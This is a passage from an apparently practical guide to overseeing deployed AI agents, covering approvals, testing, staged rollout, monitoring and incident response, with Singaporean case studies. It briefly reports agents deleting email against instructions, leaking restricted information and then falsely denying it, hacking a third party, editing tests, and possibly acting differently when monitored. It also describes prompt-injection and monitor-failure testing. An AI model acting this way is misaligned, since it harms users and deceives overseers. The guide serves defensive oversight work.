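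Ordinary software should generate as much of this as possible. The agent's own explanation may be wrong, and the trial with the coin flip suggests that even an honest one can influence people too much. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations from its automated check so that Claude cannot persuade the check to approve an action. People need some explanation, but it can appear below the facts. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of old and new code were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without close review. These developers may simply be more careful, though the comparison also gives them something specific to check.

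The form of a reviewer's response should also fit the request. A yes or no is enough for access to a database, but a reviewer may need to edit a plan, and IMDA suggests asking for a written reason for high-risk decisions. The retailer should require written reasons in only a few cases, or engineers will start pasting in the same sentence every time.

### When nobody is available to approve

IMDA recommends that the system deny an action by default if the reviewer is asleep or the approval system fails. It should also deny any action for which the company has no approval policy. The system must never treat a lack of response as approval, however long the agent has waited. Claude Code's auto mode follows this principle. According to Anthropic, it stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is present.

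An incident in February 2026 shows why the software has to enforce the wait for approval. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. As in the Replit incident, the rule existed only as an instruction, and it appears to have been lost when the agent condensed the messages to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting email, and Yue had to run to her computer because she could not stop it from her phone.

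Denying a request can cause harm. If the agent finds the tax fault at 2 a.m. and nobody can approve the repair, the shop overcharges customers until morning. The retailer can name a deputy for each reviewer and approve a few safe responses in advance, such as restoring the last working version of the checkout page. The agent can also prepare the repair and queue it while it does other work. For jobs that are dangerous to leave half finished, such as moving a database, the agent should get approval before it starts.

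### Approving actions or keeping every decision

Two cases in IMDA's guidance divide the work between people and agents in very different ways. CodeBuddy, a coding agent that engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent use, asks for approval according to the type of action:

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Reading files | No approval |
| Editing files | Approval, which lasts for the session |
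| Running commands | Approval, which then stays in force for that project or command |
| Fetching something from the network | Approval |
| Using an outside tool through MCP | Rules to allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check when someone first connects a new server |

Organisations and users can tighten or loosen these rules for each project. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects. For example, it tells the user that a database backup will not alter the original.

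The type of action is an imperfect guide to its risk. Reading a file needs no approval, but the file might contain a password. A lasting approval reduces fatigue but can cover more than the user intended. Tencent addresses this by asking again when a permitted command returns in a suspicious form, such as when a command that used to fetch documentation now also writes an unexpected file. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to let some commands through automatically, and that many of these rules were broad enough to let through almost anything.

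Bank of Singapore, owned by the Singaporean bank OCBC, lets its agents draft memos on customers' wealth but leaves every decision to staff. The agents work from tax filings, company reports and property documents. Staff check the agents' assessment of these documents and later validate the memo.

The bank's agents have no harmful commands to run, so reviewers cannot hastily approve one, but automation bias remains. Much like the analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial, the bank's reviewers are experts who receive a well-argued case from an agent and sign their names to the conclusion. A memo that leaves out a suspicious payment may be harder to spot than a dangerous command, because nothing on the page looks wrong. The bank could have staff assess a sample of customers from the original documents before they see the agent's draft, then compare their assessments with it.

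Tencent's approach suits work with hundreds of small steps, most of which engineers can test or reverse. OCBC's approach suits a small number of serious decisions about people, where saving time on reading and drafting is useful even if staff still decide every case. Neither company's account covers how often its reviewers catch an error.

### Checking that the oversight is real

IMDA recommends that organisations track the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes. A low rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything without thinking. It may also mean that the agent is good. In this made-up example, two teams each review 1,000 requests and have the same override rate:

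| | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 10 | 100 |
| Share of them that the reviewer catches | 100% | 10% |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Bad actions approved | 0 | 90 |

Response times help to distinguish the two. An engineer who approves a 500-line change in four seconds has not read it. But a quick answer to a simple request may be fine, and a slow one may only mean that she was away from her desk, so the retailer should compare each response time with the length and difficulty of the request. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', though such a reviewer could be either careless or the only one paying attention.

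A company can measure a reviewer's attention directly by planting requests it knows are bad, making sure that approving them has no effect, and counting how many she refuses. If she rejects a share *r* of real requests and a share *c* of planted ones, then roughly *r*/*c* of the real requests were bad. The inattentive reviewer in the table rejected 1% of real requests and 10% of planted ones, so about 10% of the real requests were bad, and she stopped only a tenth of those.

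The estimate assumes that she never rejects a good request and that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Planting an obviously destructive command would overstate how well she notices a wrong tax rate. Small samples can also mislead, since a reviewer who misses 14% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching 20 planted ones in a row. The retailer can plant a few errors every week and add up the results over several months. It should tell engineers that it plants errors, but not when. If the results are poor, it should first reduce the number of requests. If it rewards engineers for a high override rate, they will look for reasons to reject requests.

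All these measures assume that a person gave the approval, but that is hard to verify when agents share employees' accounts. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology start-up where agents shared accounts in this way and approvals of code changes served as evidence of compliance. Companies also differ on whether software may approve changes at all. According to the same study, Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal code change but do not approve any, while GitHub's review agents can approve changes.

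### Dividing the duties inside the organisation

Someone has to choose the checkpoints, build them, staff them and find out whether they work. PwC Singapore, part of the international accounting and consulting network, divides the duties for a group of agents that draft sections of internal reports. The right-hand column shows how the retailer might do the same:

| Duty | At PwC Singapore | At the retailer |
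|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the use is appropriate and that people oversee it | Use case owner | Manager who owns the deployment |
| Assess risks and advise on access and controls | Technology risk management team | Security team |
| Build and maintain the agents, and manage changes of model | AI Factory, the in-house development team | Engineers who set up the coding agent |
| Check and approve the output before anyone relies on it | Subject specialists who use the drafts | Engineer on call |

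In this arrangement, the developers are not the only ones judging the risks of their system, and individual users do not have to notice when a new model changes how the system behaves. But the specialists who approve the drafts also want them finished. At the retailer, the employee who asked for the tax repair should not approve its release.

In IMDA's guidance, PwC does not say who measures the quality of the reviews. The use case owner is the natural choice, being already accountable for whether oversight is adequate. At the retailer, the manager would also have to set aside the engineer's 20 or 80 minutes a day and support her when a refusal delays a release. Supervising agents is tiring even when they save time overall. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the ten listed supervision activities very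 or extremely demanding.

### Keeping the skills that reviewers need

An engineer can recognise a bad repair partly because she has made many repairs herself. If the agent makes every repair, her skills may fade, and new colleagues may never learn them. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of Anthropic's research on its own staff, quotes an engineer who said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". According to Deseret News (2025), a senior engineer in the same research said junior staff now came to them with fewer questions, but also thought AI often answered those questions faster and better. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior posts have since become a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring.

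This evidence shows changes in habits and hiring but doesn't measure whether skills are declining. The concern is still reasonable, because any decline could go unnoticed for years, until the agent fails. IMDA warns that staff may then be unable to do critical work by hand. It advises organisations to identify the core skills of each job and give people enough training and practice to keep them.

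About half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues sometimes work without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Reviewers also need to learn how agents typically fail. IMDA reports that X0PA, which sells recruitment software, trains recruiters to expect its agents to misread unusual careers.

The retailer could have each engineer make one repair a week without the agent, and let junior staff diagnose some faults before they see the agent's answer. If a repair takes three hours by hand and 20 minutes with the agent, repairing by hand adds two hours and 40 minutes to each engineer's week. The manager should subtract that time from the agent's expected savings, or the manual repairs will be the first thing the team drops when it is busy.

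## Testing before release and widening use in stages

Reviewers miss some bad repairs, so the retailer needs to know how often the agent proposes one. It can learn part of this before launch by running the agent on a copy of the shop, where a wrong tax rate affects no real orders. It can learn more by giving the agent a little real work, then giving it more if the results are good.

### What a test has to cover

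The simplest test checks only the final result, such as whether the checkout page now charges 8%. An agent can pass that test even if it opened the payroll file along the way or skipped an approval. IMDA therefore advises organisations to test the whole workflow, including whether the agent calls the right tools, with the right inputs and in the right order. For the tax repair, the tests might look like this:

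| What to test | Set-up | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The checkout charges 7% when the rate is 8% | The page charges 8% and nothing else has changed |
| Tool calls | The agent can open more files than it needs | It opens only files that bear on the fault |
| Procedure | Company rules require a new automatic test for each repair | It adds one and leaves the old tests alone |
| Requests for approval | The repair is ready, but nobody answers the request | It waits |
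| Recovery from errors | The tax database stops responding halfway through | It tries again or reports the problem, and does not guess the rate |
| Several agents together | The coding agent's notes contain a wrong rate | The invoicing agent checks the rate before using it |

For groups of agents, IMDA also recommends checking what happens to the others when an attacker has taken over one of them.

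*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a check of the final result can miss. Researchers at the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes gave three models 12 routine tasks, such as handling a refund, with no attacker involved. Each model did every task ten times in each institute's test system, and another model graded each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria. The models met between 74% and 100% of the criteria, but they met all of them in only 15% to 58% of runs. In one task, a pushy customer asked for information about a supplier that the agent was not allowed to share. In the Singaporean runs, two of the models did the task itself perfectly every time but never met all the safety criteria.

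Testers need a log of an agent's actions because the agent's own report may be false. One agent in the study recognised that a warning about a customer was for supervisors only, disclosed it anyway, and then reported that it had not. An incompetent agent can also look safe, because it may fail before it has a chance to do harm, for example by never sending the email that could have leaked information. Baek and colleagues therefore left a safety criterion out of the score when the agent had not reached the relevant step, and counted how often this happened.

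Ordinary software can check whether the agent called the release tool, but a person or another model has to judge the agent's reasoning. Baek and colleagues made that judgment easier by asking factual questions, such as whether any email contained an access key, instead of asking whether it contained "sensitive information". People then checked a tenth of the runs.

The tests can also be wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discarded 24 of the 50 simulated airline requests in a well-known test set because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Results also depend on the test software. On the same six tasks, one model that Baek and colleagues tested got everything right in 58% of runs in the Singaporean system and 35% in the Korean one. A deployer can use such scores to compare agents within one system, but they are a poor guide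 to how an agent will perform in the deployer's own system.

### Repeating each test

An agent may handle the same request differently each time, because language models usually generate text partly at random. One success shows that the agent can do the task, but is weak evidence of how often it will. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) nonetheless found that researchers too often report scores from a single run.

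Success rates multiply over independent runs, as they do over the steps of a long task. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of completing five runs without a failure, and a 12% chance of completing 20.

Some published scores measure the chance that an agent succeeds in at least one of several attempts, rather than in all of them. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Over three attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once and a 34% chance of succeeding every time. The higher figure is useful if an engineer can pick the best of three draft repairs, but the lower one matters if the agent releases its repairs by itself. The gap was also large in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, where an agent running on the model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of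 one group of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 31% all three times.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in a few. Suppose two agents both average 90%, but one succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while the other always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Over five runs of each task, the first agent completes about 59% of the tasks without a failure, and the second completes 90%. The second is also easier to manage, because the retailer can find out which tasks it fails and leave them to engineers. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends sorting tasks into those an agent solves every time, sometimes or never.

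Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, five times on each task and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail on purpose, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. The retailer should therefore vary the wording when it repeats a test, since one employee will write "fix the sales tax" and another "customers are paying too much".

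### How many flawless trials are enough

Suppose the agent completes *n* trials without a single failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because an agent that rarely fails will often have a clean record over a short period. If it fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

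(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

A retailer whose agent completes 300 trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, likewise plans for a few hundred runs in each condition to support a claim that agents cause damage less than 1% of the time.

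The bill grows quickly as the required error rate falls. In the earlier example, where an irreversible error cost $20,000, automation paid only if the agent erred on fewer than 0.095% of tasks. Showing that takes about 3 ÷ 0.00095, or 3,160 flawless trials. At $1 a run, the agent's work would cost $3,160. If a person needed five minutes to check each result, the checking would take more than 260 hours. Where an error cost only $50 and the agent could be wrong 38% of the time, seven flawless trials would be enough. (The shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials, so this figure comes from the full equation.)

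A good agent can easily fail the stricter test. If its true error rate were 0.05%, about half the limit, it would have only a 21% chance of completing 3,160 trials without an error. The retailer could allow one failure, but would then need about 5,000 trials for the same confidence. It should choose between the two plans before testing starts. If an engineer changes the agent to fix the cause of a failure, testing has to start over, because the earlier trials were of a different agent.

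Tests may also leave it unclear whether an agent is good enough. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", alongside pass and fail. In its example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time, but after 50 trials its true success rate could still be as low as 79%. More trials would help, but for rare, serious errors it is often easier to make the error reversible than to prove that it almost never happens.

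### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of the jobs the agent will do later. Attacks break this assumption, because an attacker looks for a wording that works and then reuses it. Thousands of trials without a failure on ordinary fault reports therefore provide almost no evidence of how the agent would handle a report written to steal a password. The retailer needs separate tests in which people or software adapt their attacks to its defences.

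The retailer also can't rely on earlier trials once the provider updates the model, because those trials tested a different combination of model, instructions and tools. It should ask the provider for a fixed version of the model where one is available, and repeat the tests before switching to a new version.

Unrepresentative tests are harder to notice. Summer Yue's small test inbox, for example, did not reveal how her agent would treat her real one. Adding more trials doesn't help if they are nearly identical. If the retailer produces 3,160 trials by changing the product names in 30 fault reports, it has tested something closer to 30 cases, and an agent could pass all 30 and still have a failure rate of 10%. Baek and colleagues also saw signs that agents recognised they were in a simulation, so they might act differently at work. More realistic tests reduce these problems, but IMDA warns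 that realism can mean giving an untested agent tools that affect the outside world.

A clean record also depends on what the tester looked for. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises that when a study finds no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the retailer's software checks only the tax rate, it will count a run as flawless even if the agent leaked customer details.

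### Data boundaries at City Developments

The Singapore property company City Developments Limited (CDL) has a system of agents that answers its managers' questions about the business. CDL worried that managers could use the system to get figures from parts of the business they had no right to see. Before launch, CDL had Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, test for this in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a testing scheme that IMDA extended to agents in July 2025, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents prompt injections* (2025).

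In CDL's system, a supervising agent reads each question, checks the user's role and passes the question to an agent for the relevant domain. IMDA describes how Knovel tested seven user accounts against four domains (property, finance, commercial and hospitality), giving 28 combinations that the system should either allow or block. The testers logged in with a restricted account, asked some permitted questions, and then moved indirectly towards a forbidden domain. For example, a property manager might end up asking about a hotel's last-quarter revenue. The testers compared the answers with those given to an authorised account to see whether the system had leaked a real figure or made one up. They also supplied partly correct versions of the system's hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them.

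The system blocked most direct attempts and refused an indirect request at the start of a new conversation. But it complied when the testers made the same indirect request after several legitimate questions. Neither the friendly conversation nor the indirect wording was enough by itself, so a test with one question per conversation would have missed the leak.

The system also gave different answers to different wordings of the same question. When asked for the average time until a property's leases expired, it gave 0.02 years for one wording and 0.0177 for another, and it sometimes replied "unknown" when the figure existed.

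CDL's repairs closed the leak and made the figures consistent, but the system then began refusing to explain how it had reached its answers, although it had explained them properly before. Knovel found this by rerunning the earlier tests. The whole exercise covered about 1,000 interactions and took Knovel around 240 hours and CDL's technical team around 50.

The tests show that a permission check can fail when it depends on an agent's interpretation of a conversation. If the database itself checks which account is making the request, a persuasive conversation does not affect the check. Because the testers were trying to break the system, their results do not measure how often it would leak in ordinary use.

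### Computer-use agents in Singapore's public services

CDL's agents only answered questions. In August 2025, Google and three Singaporean agencies (IMDA, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency, or CSA) began a four-month trial of agents that operate a web browser as a person would. CSA's *AI Agents* (2026) describes three uses with different levels of risk: checking government websites for faults, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping people apply for social assistance.

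For the website checks, the testers planted faults such as inactive pages and filler text, which the agent correctly identified. For the chatbot tests, they gave it prompts based on real attempts to get around safety rules, in many lengths, languages and formats. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI agents sandbox reveals efficiency gains but also significant risks* reports that the agent entered these prompts with close to full accuracy. It was worse at copying the chatbots' longer replies, because it had to read them from screenshots. Early on, the model's own content filters also blocked some of the test prompts as harmful, which shows that filters suited to public use can obstruct safety testing.

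The assistance forms caused more serious problems. Testers gave the agent personal details that an application did not need, and the agent included them in what IMDA calls a significant number of cases. In its reasoning logs, the agent sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to use everything it had received. The two mistakes need different instructions to correct them.

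The team also hid hostile instructions in web pages and in a malicious chatbot's replies, and the agent sometimes visited web addresses the chatbot gave it. IMDA suggests a list of approved websites as one remedy.

CSA's account gives no failure rates, and Google, which helped to run the trial, develops agents of this kind. The trial is therefore better evidence of how such agents fail than of how often they fail. It still supports releasing the same agent for some jobs before others, because a mistake in checking a public website wastes an engineer's time, while a mistake on an assistance form can expose someone's finances or delay money they need.

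### GovTech's coding agents

GovTech had tried AI coding tools before it used agents. *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development* (Ng, Fauzi and colleagues, 2024) found that GovTech's developers worked 21–28% faster with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In October 2025, GovTech introduced Windsurf and Copilot's agent mode, two agents that could plan and carry out several steps. It added Claude Code in April 2026. Before the rollout, it tested for common failures and attacks, including compromised MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside tools.

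IMDA's account of the rollout, from May 2026, describes two phases:

| | First phase, from October 2025 | Second phase, just beginning in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had access | GovTech's own employees | Developers in other government agencies, then outside vendors and contractors |
| Outside tools | None; no MCP servers | Approved MCP servers, starting with the design tool Figma, for GovTech's developers first |
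| Systems | No critical infrastructure; lower levels of data access | Not specified |

GovTech started with its own staff because it could train a small group within one organisation. The agents could write and run code in a developer's workspace, but GovTech withheld MCP, so they could not use it to reach other services. Developers got some of the benefit early while GovTech set up central logs and a controlled way to connect to approved servers. It also had people attack these safeguards to see whether they worked.

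GovTech changed its plans for the second phase based on the first. Besides letting agents run some commands in isolated environments, it fixed faults in its network settings. Its first design for connecting to MCP servers required each developer to set up a complicated container and GovTech to host some of the infrastructure. The revised design uses the isolation built into the coding tools and, where possible, a connection service managed by the internet company Cloudflare. This is easier for developers, who might otherwise look for a way around the controls, but it makes GovTech more dependent on other companies' software.

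GovTech widened the group of users and the set of tools on separate schedules. Developers in other agencies could start with the agents' built-in abilities while GovTech's own developers tried out the outside connections. Separating the two would make the cause of any problem easier to find. Access within the organisation still depends on an engineer's role and how sensitive the code is, according to GovTech's *Building better, faster*.

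GovTech's reported lessons are mostly about convenience and set-up. GovTech does not give the agents' error rate, the result that justified the second phase, or a result that would have prevented it. The case is a good model for the order in which to widen access, but it does not show deployers how to decide whether an agent is ready.

GovTech is taking a similar approach with AI Assistant Desk, a set of agents for office work. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* describes a pilot with some public officers before a release to around 150,000, which GovTech planned for later in 2026. The article also describes a register of who owns each agent. Malay Mail (2026) reports that GovTech can block functions such as deleting files or emailing people outside the government.

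### Moving forward and going back

A deployer should decide what counts as good enough before it sees the test results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the agent achieves. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results in advance and keeping them separate, so that a high success rate cannot make up for broken rules. *READY or Not* (2026), which tests agents on clinical cases, chose its thresholds on one set of cases and fixed them before using another set. Rabanser and colleagues also want stricter standards for more autonomous agents. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but may be unacceptable when no one does.

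The retailer's plan might change one thing at each stage:

| Stage | Widen after | Go back if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Invented faults on a copy of the shop | 300 runs without an attempt at a forbidden action | The agent cannot go back further, so engineers fix it and restart the count |
| 2. Real faults on the staff website; an engineer releases each repair | 60 repairs without a serious error | The agent attempts a forbidden action |
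| 3. Real faults on the public shop; an engineer releases each repair | Another 60 repairs without a serious error | A customer pays a wrong amount, or engineers find five minor errors in 100 repairs |
| 4. The agent releases changes to text and layout; an engineer releases the rest | No further stage planned | The agent releases a change to anything else |

By the rule of three, 300 clean runs show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and 60 clean repairs show that it is below 5%. Shorter records prove very little. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) calculates that an agent could still fail up to 25.9% of the time after ten clean approvals, a common rule of thumb.

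The company should count the errors in what the agent proposed, before an engineer corrected them. If it counts only the errors left after review, a careful reviewer will make a poor agent look ready to work unsupervised. Errors that reviewers miss will also make the agent look better than it is, so the planted requests that measure reviewers' attention are useful too.

At ten repairs a week, 60 repairs take six weeks, but 3,160 would take six years. That is too long for the retailer to wait for enough real repairs to justify removing the checkpoint from a very costly, irreversible action. It can keep the checkpoint, run many realistic tests, or find a way to make the action reversible.

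One serious error is enough reason to return to the previous stage, even if it might have been bad luck, because the retailer can't risk waiting for a second. Minor errors need a threshold. If the retailer expects them in 2% of repairs, there is only about a 5% chance of seeing five or more in 100 repairs, so five is a reasonable point at which to go back and investigate.

Changes to the agent or its surroundings should also trigger a review. The triggers IMDA lists are new models and tools, changes in the business, declining performance and new legal requirements. It suggests a light review for a small change to the instructions and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. CDL's experience is a reason to rerun the old tests even after a small repair.

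Going back to an earlier stage has to be practical as well as permitted. The retailer should keep the earlier permission settings and the last working version of the agent, and it needs enough engineers with time to do the repairs themselves. By stage 4, the team may have taken on other work in the hours the agent saved. The manager should plan for that before she widens the agent's access, while nobody depends on it yet.

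## Monitoring agents in use and responding when they fail

The retailer can return its agent to an earlier stage only if somebody notices that it has begun to fail. Tests before release cover the situations their designers thought of, but customers, documents and other agents keep creating new ones. Monitoring can catch some failures that tests miss, and the company then needs a plan for dealing with them.

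### What to log and who reads it

IMDA advises organisations to decide what their logs are for before choosing what to record, because different uses require different information. An automatic check that can block a payment needs a few facts within seconds, while an engineer explaining a wrong tax rate needs to see everything the agent read and did. IMDA gives priority to high-risk actions, such as changing database records or moving money, and recommends that nobody be able to delete the record of a failure.

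Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the records that investigators need to explain a failure. In the tax case, these would include:

- the instructions, the employee's request and every document the agent read, among them the out-of-date rate;
- the agent's actions and each tool's reply, including the edit to the test;
- the model's written reasoning, which might explain why it trusted the old rate but is not always accurate;
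- the exact versions of the model, software and tools, so that engineers can try to reproduce the error;
- times and session numbers that link the coding agent's notes to the invoices based on them.

Complete logs also contain customers' details and cost money to store. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping everything for a default period, and for longer if an agent handles money or an investigation is under way. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers had agreements under which it normally stored nothing. A retailer that discovers a wrong rate at the end of the quarter may therefore have only its own logs to work from.

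Logs and alerts help only if someone acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, before its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. According to CyberScoop, the behaviour behind the breach had first appeared more than two months earlier. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible only when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and found that they had already been revoked.

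The retailer could have software scan every action, send urgent alerts to the engineer on call, and give the security team a weekly sample of actions that raised no alert. The team may then find problems that nobody thought to write an alert for. The retailer should also name a deputy to receive any urgent alert that the engineer does not answer within, say, 15 minutes.

### Why most alerts are false

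Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a large company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- real alerts: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- false alerts: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- total: 10,089

Only about one in 112 of the alerts is real. At two minutes per alert, reviewers would spend 336 hours finding 90 harmful actions. A detector that caught every harmful action would add only ten real alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help far more, because it would remove about 9,000 false alerts.

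The company can also pass each alert to a second check before a person sees it. If that check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it will confirm 81 of the 90 real alerts but only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Another option is to monitor only high-risk actions. Suppose 20,000 of the million actions are high-risk and include 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The results would then be:

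| Arrangement | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Review time | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, all actions | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 336 hours | 10 |
| Two checks, all actions | 81 | 100 | 45% | 6 hours | 19 |
| One detector, high-risk actions only | 72 | 199 | 27% | 9 hours | 28 |
| Two checks, high-risk actions only | 65 | 2 | 97% | 2 hours | 35 |

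Each arrangement that saves reviewers' time also misses more harmful actions. Whether the time saved is worth it depends on how much harm the missed actions cause, and on whether tired reviewers would have recognised all 90 real alerts among 10,089.

The second check helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two language models reading the same log may well flag the same harmless action. If the second check dismissed only half of the false alerts, about 5,000 would remain, and fewer than 2% of all alerts would be real. The second check works better if it uses different evidence, for example by comparing a new tax rate with the finance department's table.

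At the same rates, the retailer's 400 actions a day would produce about four false alarms a day and one harmful action every 25 days. The engineer would dismiss roughly 100 false alarms for each harmful action, and would probably start to ignore the alerts. If every alert also paused the agent for half an hour, the company would lose about two hours of the agent's work a day.

### Which events should pause an agent

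IMDA describes three ways to trigger an alert: fixed thresholds, statistical searches for unusual behaviour, and agents that watch other agents. It recommends matching the response to the danger. The retailer might use these rules:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A repair takes much longer than usual | Add it to the weekly review |
| The agent changes an existing test | Alert the engineer, but let the agent continue in its isolated environment |
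| The agent tries to open the payroll file, or requests the same refund 20 times in a minute | Pause the agent until the engineer has looked |
| The agent uses a password that nobody gave it, or tries to alter its logs | Stop all connected agents, revoke their passwords and return the work to staff |

Fixed rules work well for automatic pauses. An agent repairing the checkout page never needs the payroll file, for example, so a rule can pause it if it tries to open that file. A statistical detector will flag many harmless oddities, so it should usually alert a person instead. But even a doubtful alert can justify a short delay when the action is irreversible.

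### Obstacles to monitoring

These rules assume that the retailer can see what its agent is doing and knows what normal behaviour looks like. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe how often such assumptions fail. They held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers.

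Some of the obstacles are technical. Organisations lack agreed baselines for normal performance or thresholds for taking action. They often have no correct answers to compare an AI system's work against, or get them too late. Logs are scattered across different systems, so the retailer might have to piece together one incident from its code platform, its invoicing software and a payment company. Models may also behave differently when they detect monitoring.

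Monitoring long agent tasks is also expensive, qualified people are hard to hire, and human reviewers struggle to keep up as use grows. User feedback is a poor substitute because many users ignore pop-up surveys, and those who respond tend to be unhappy.

Privacy law and contracts can also prevent companies from sharing logs, and disclosing an incident can expose them to legal claims or reveal trade secrets. A deployer may not know which AI services its employees use through personal accounts.

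Participants also asked who should monitor agents, who should fix the problems found, and how often to check. A retailer can answer these questions itself and give each job one identifier that appears in every log, but it cannot make a model provider disclose how a model works.

Rao and colleagues collected opinions and previously published findings but did not measure how common each obstacle is. They held their workshops in April and May 2025, before much of the recent growth in agents, so some of the tools have probably improved since. The incentives to keep quiet about failures are less likely to have changed.

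### Which changes reopen the risk assessment

A routine change can cause more trouble than a sudden malfunction. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* describes two failures in mid-November 2026. Microsoft's cloud office services went down for about a day, and the US Federal Aviation Administration halted every departing flight in the country for over four hours. Investigators have not linked either failure to AI, but both began with a routine change whose effects the existing safeguards did not catch.

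IMDA's scheme of lighter and fuller reviews also includes an immediate new risk assessment for critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its effects. Ezell and colleagues cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after a change to its instructions. Also in 2025, OpenAI found that an update had led its GPT-4o model to flatter users. The company thought the cause might have been a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

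It therefore makes sense to judge a change by what it could affect, and to test changes together if they will go live together:

| Change at the retailer | What it could affect | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | Any of the agent's behaviour | All tests, followed by a period in which engineers release every repair |
| An engineer rewords the instructions | Usually little, occasionally a lot | The standard tests, including those for forbidden actions |
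| The agent gets a new tool or wider access | The worst error it could make | The estimate of what an error costs, and the tests against attacks |
| Suppliers start sending it messages | Who can influence or deceive it | The lists of who can change or stop the agent |
| The shop starts selling in another country | Which tax rules apply | Tests with the new country's orders |

Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep a dated log of such changes. If wrong tax rates first appear on a Tuesday, the engineer can see that the document-reading tool changed on Monday. The retailer's software should also record each day which versions are in use and raise an alert when one changes unannounced.

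### The order of a response

Suppose a customer complains that the shop has charged 7% tax instead of 8%. The engineer on call can respond in this order:

1. **Stop.** She pauses the coding agent and any helpers it has started, using a control that the agent cannot change.
2. **Contain.** She revokes their passwords, pauses the invoicing agent, and blocks access to the notes that contain the 7% figure.
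3. **Preserve records.** She copies the logs, the notes and the altered test before anyone repairs them, because a repair can overwrite evidence.
4. **Restore.** She brings back the last working checkout page, checks it, and lists every order that used the wrong rate.
5. **Notify.** The company informs its finance department, the affected customers and any supplier whose product may be at fault. The law may set deadlines for telling the authorities.
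6. **Find the causes.** A team works out why the error happened and why nobody caught it sooner.

The steps can overlap. If copying the records would take hours while customers keep paying the wrong tax, she should take the checkout offline or accept losing some evidence. If passwords leak, the company should warn customers at once so they can change their passwords before anyone else uses them.

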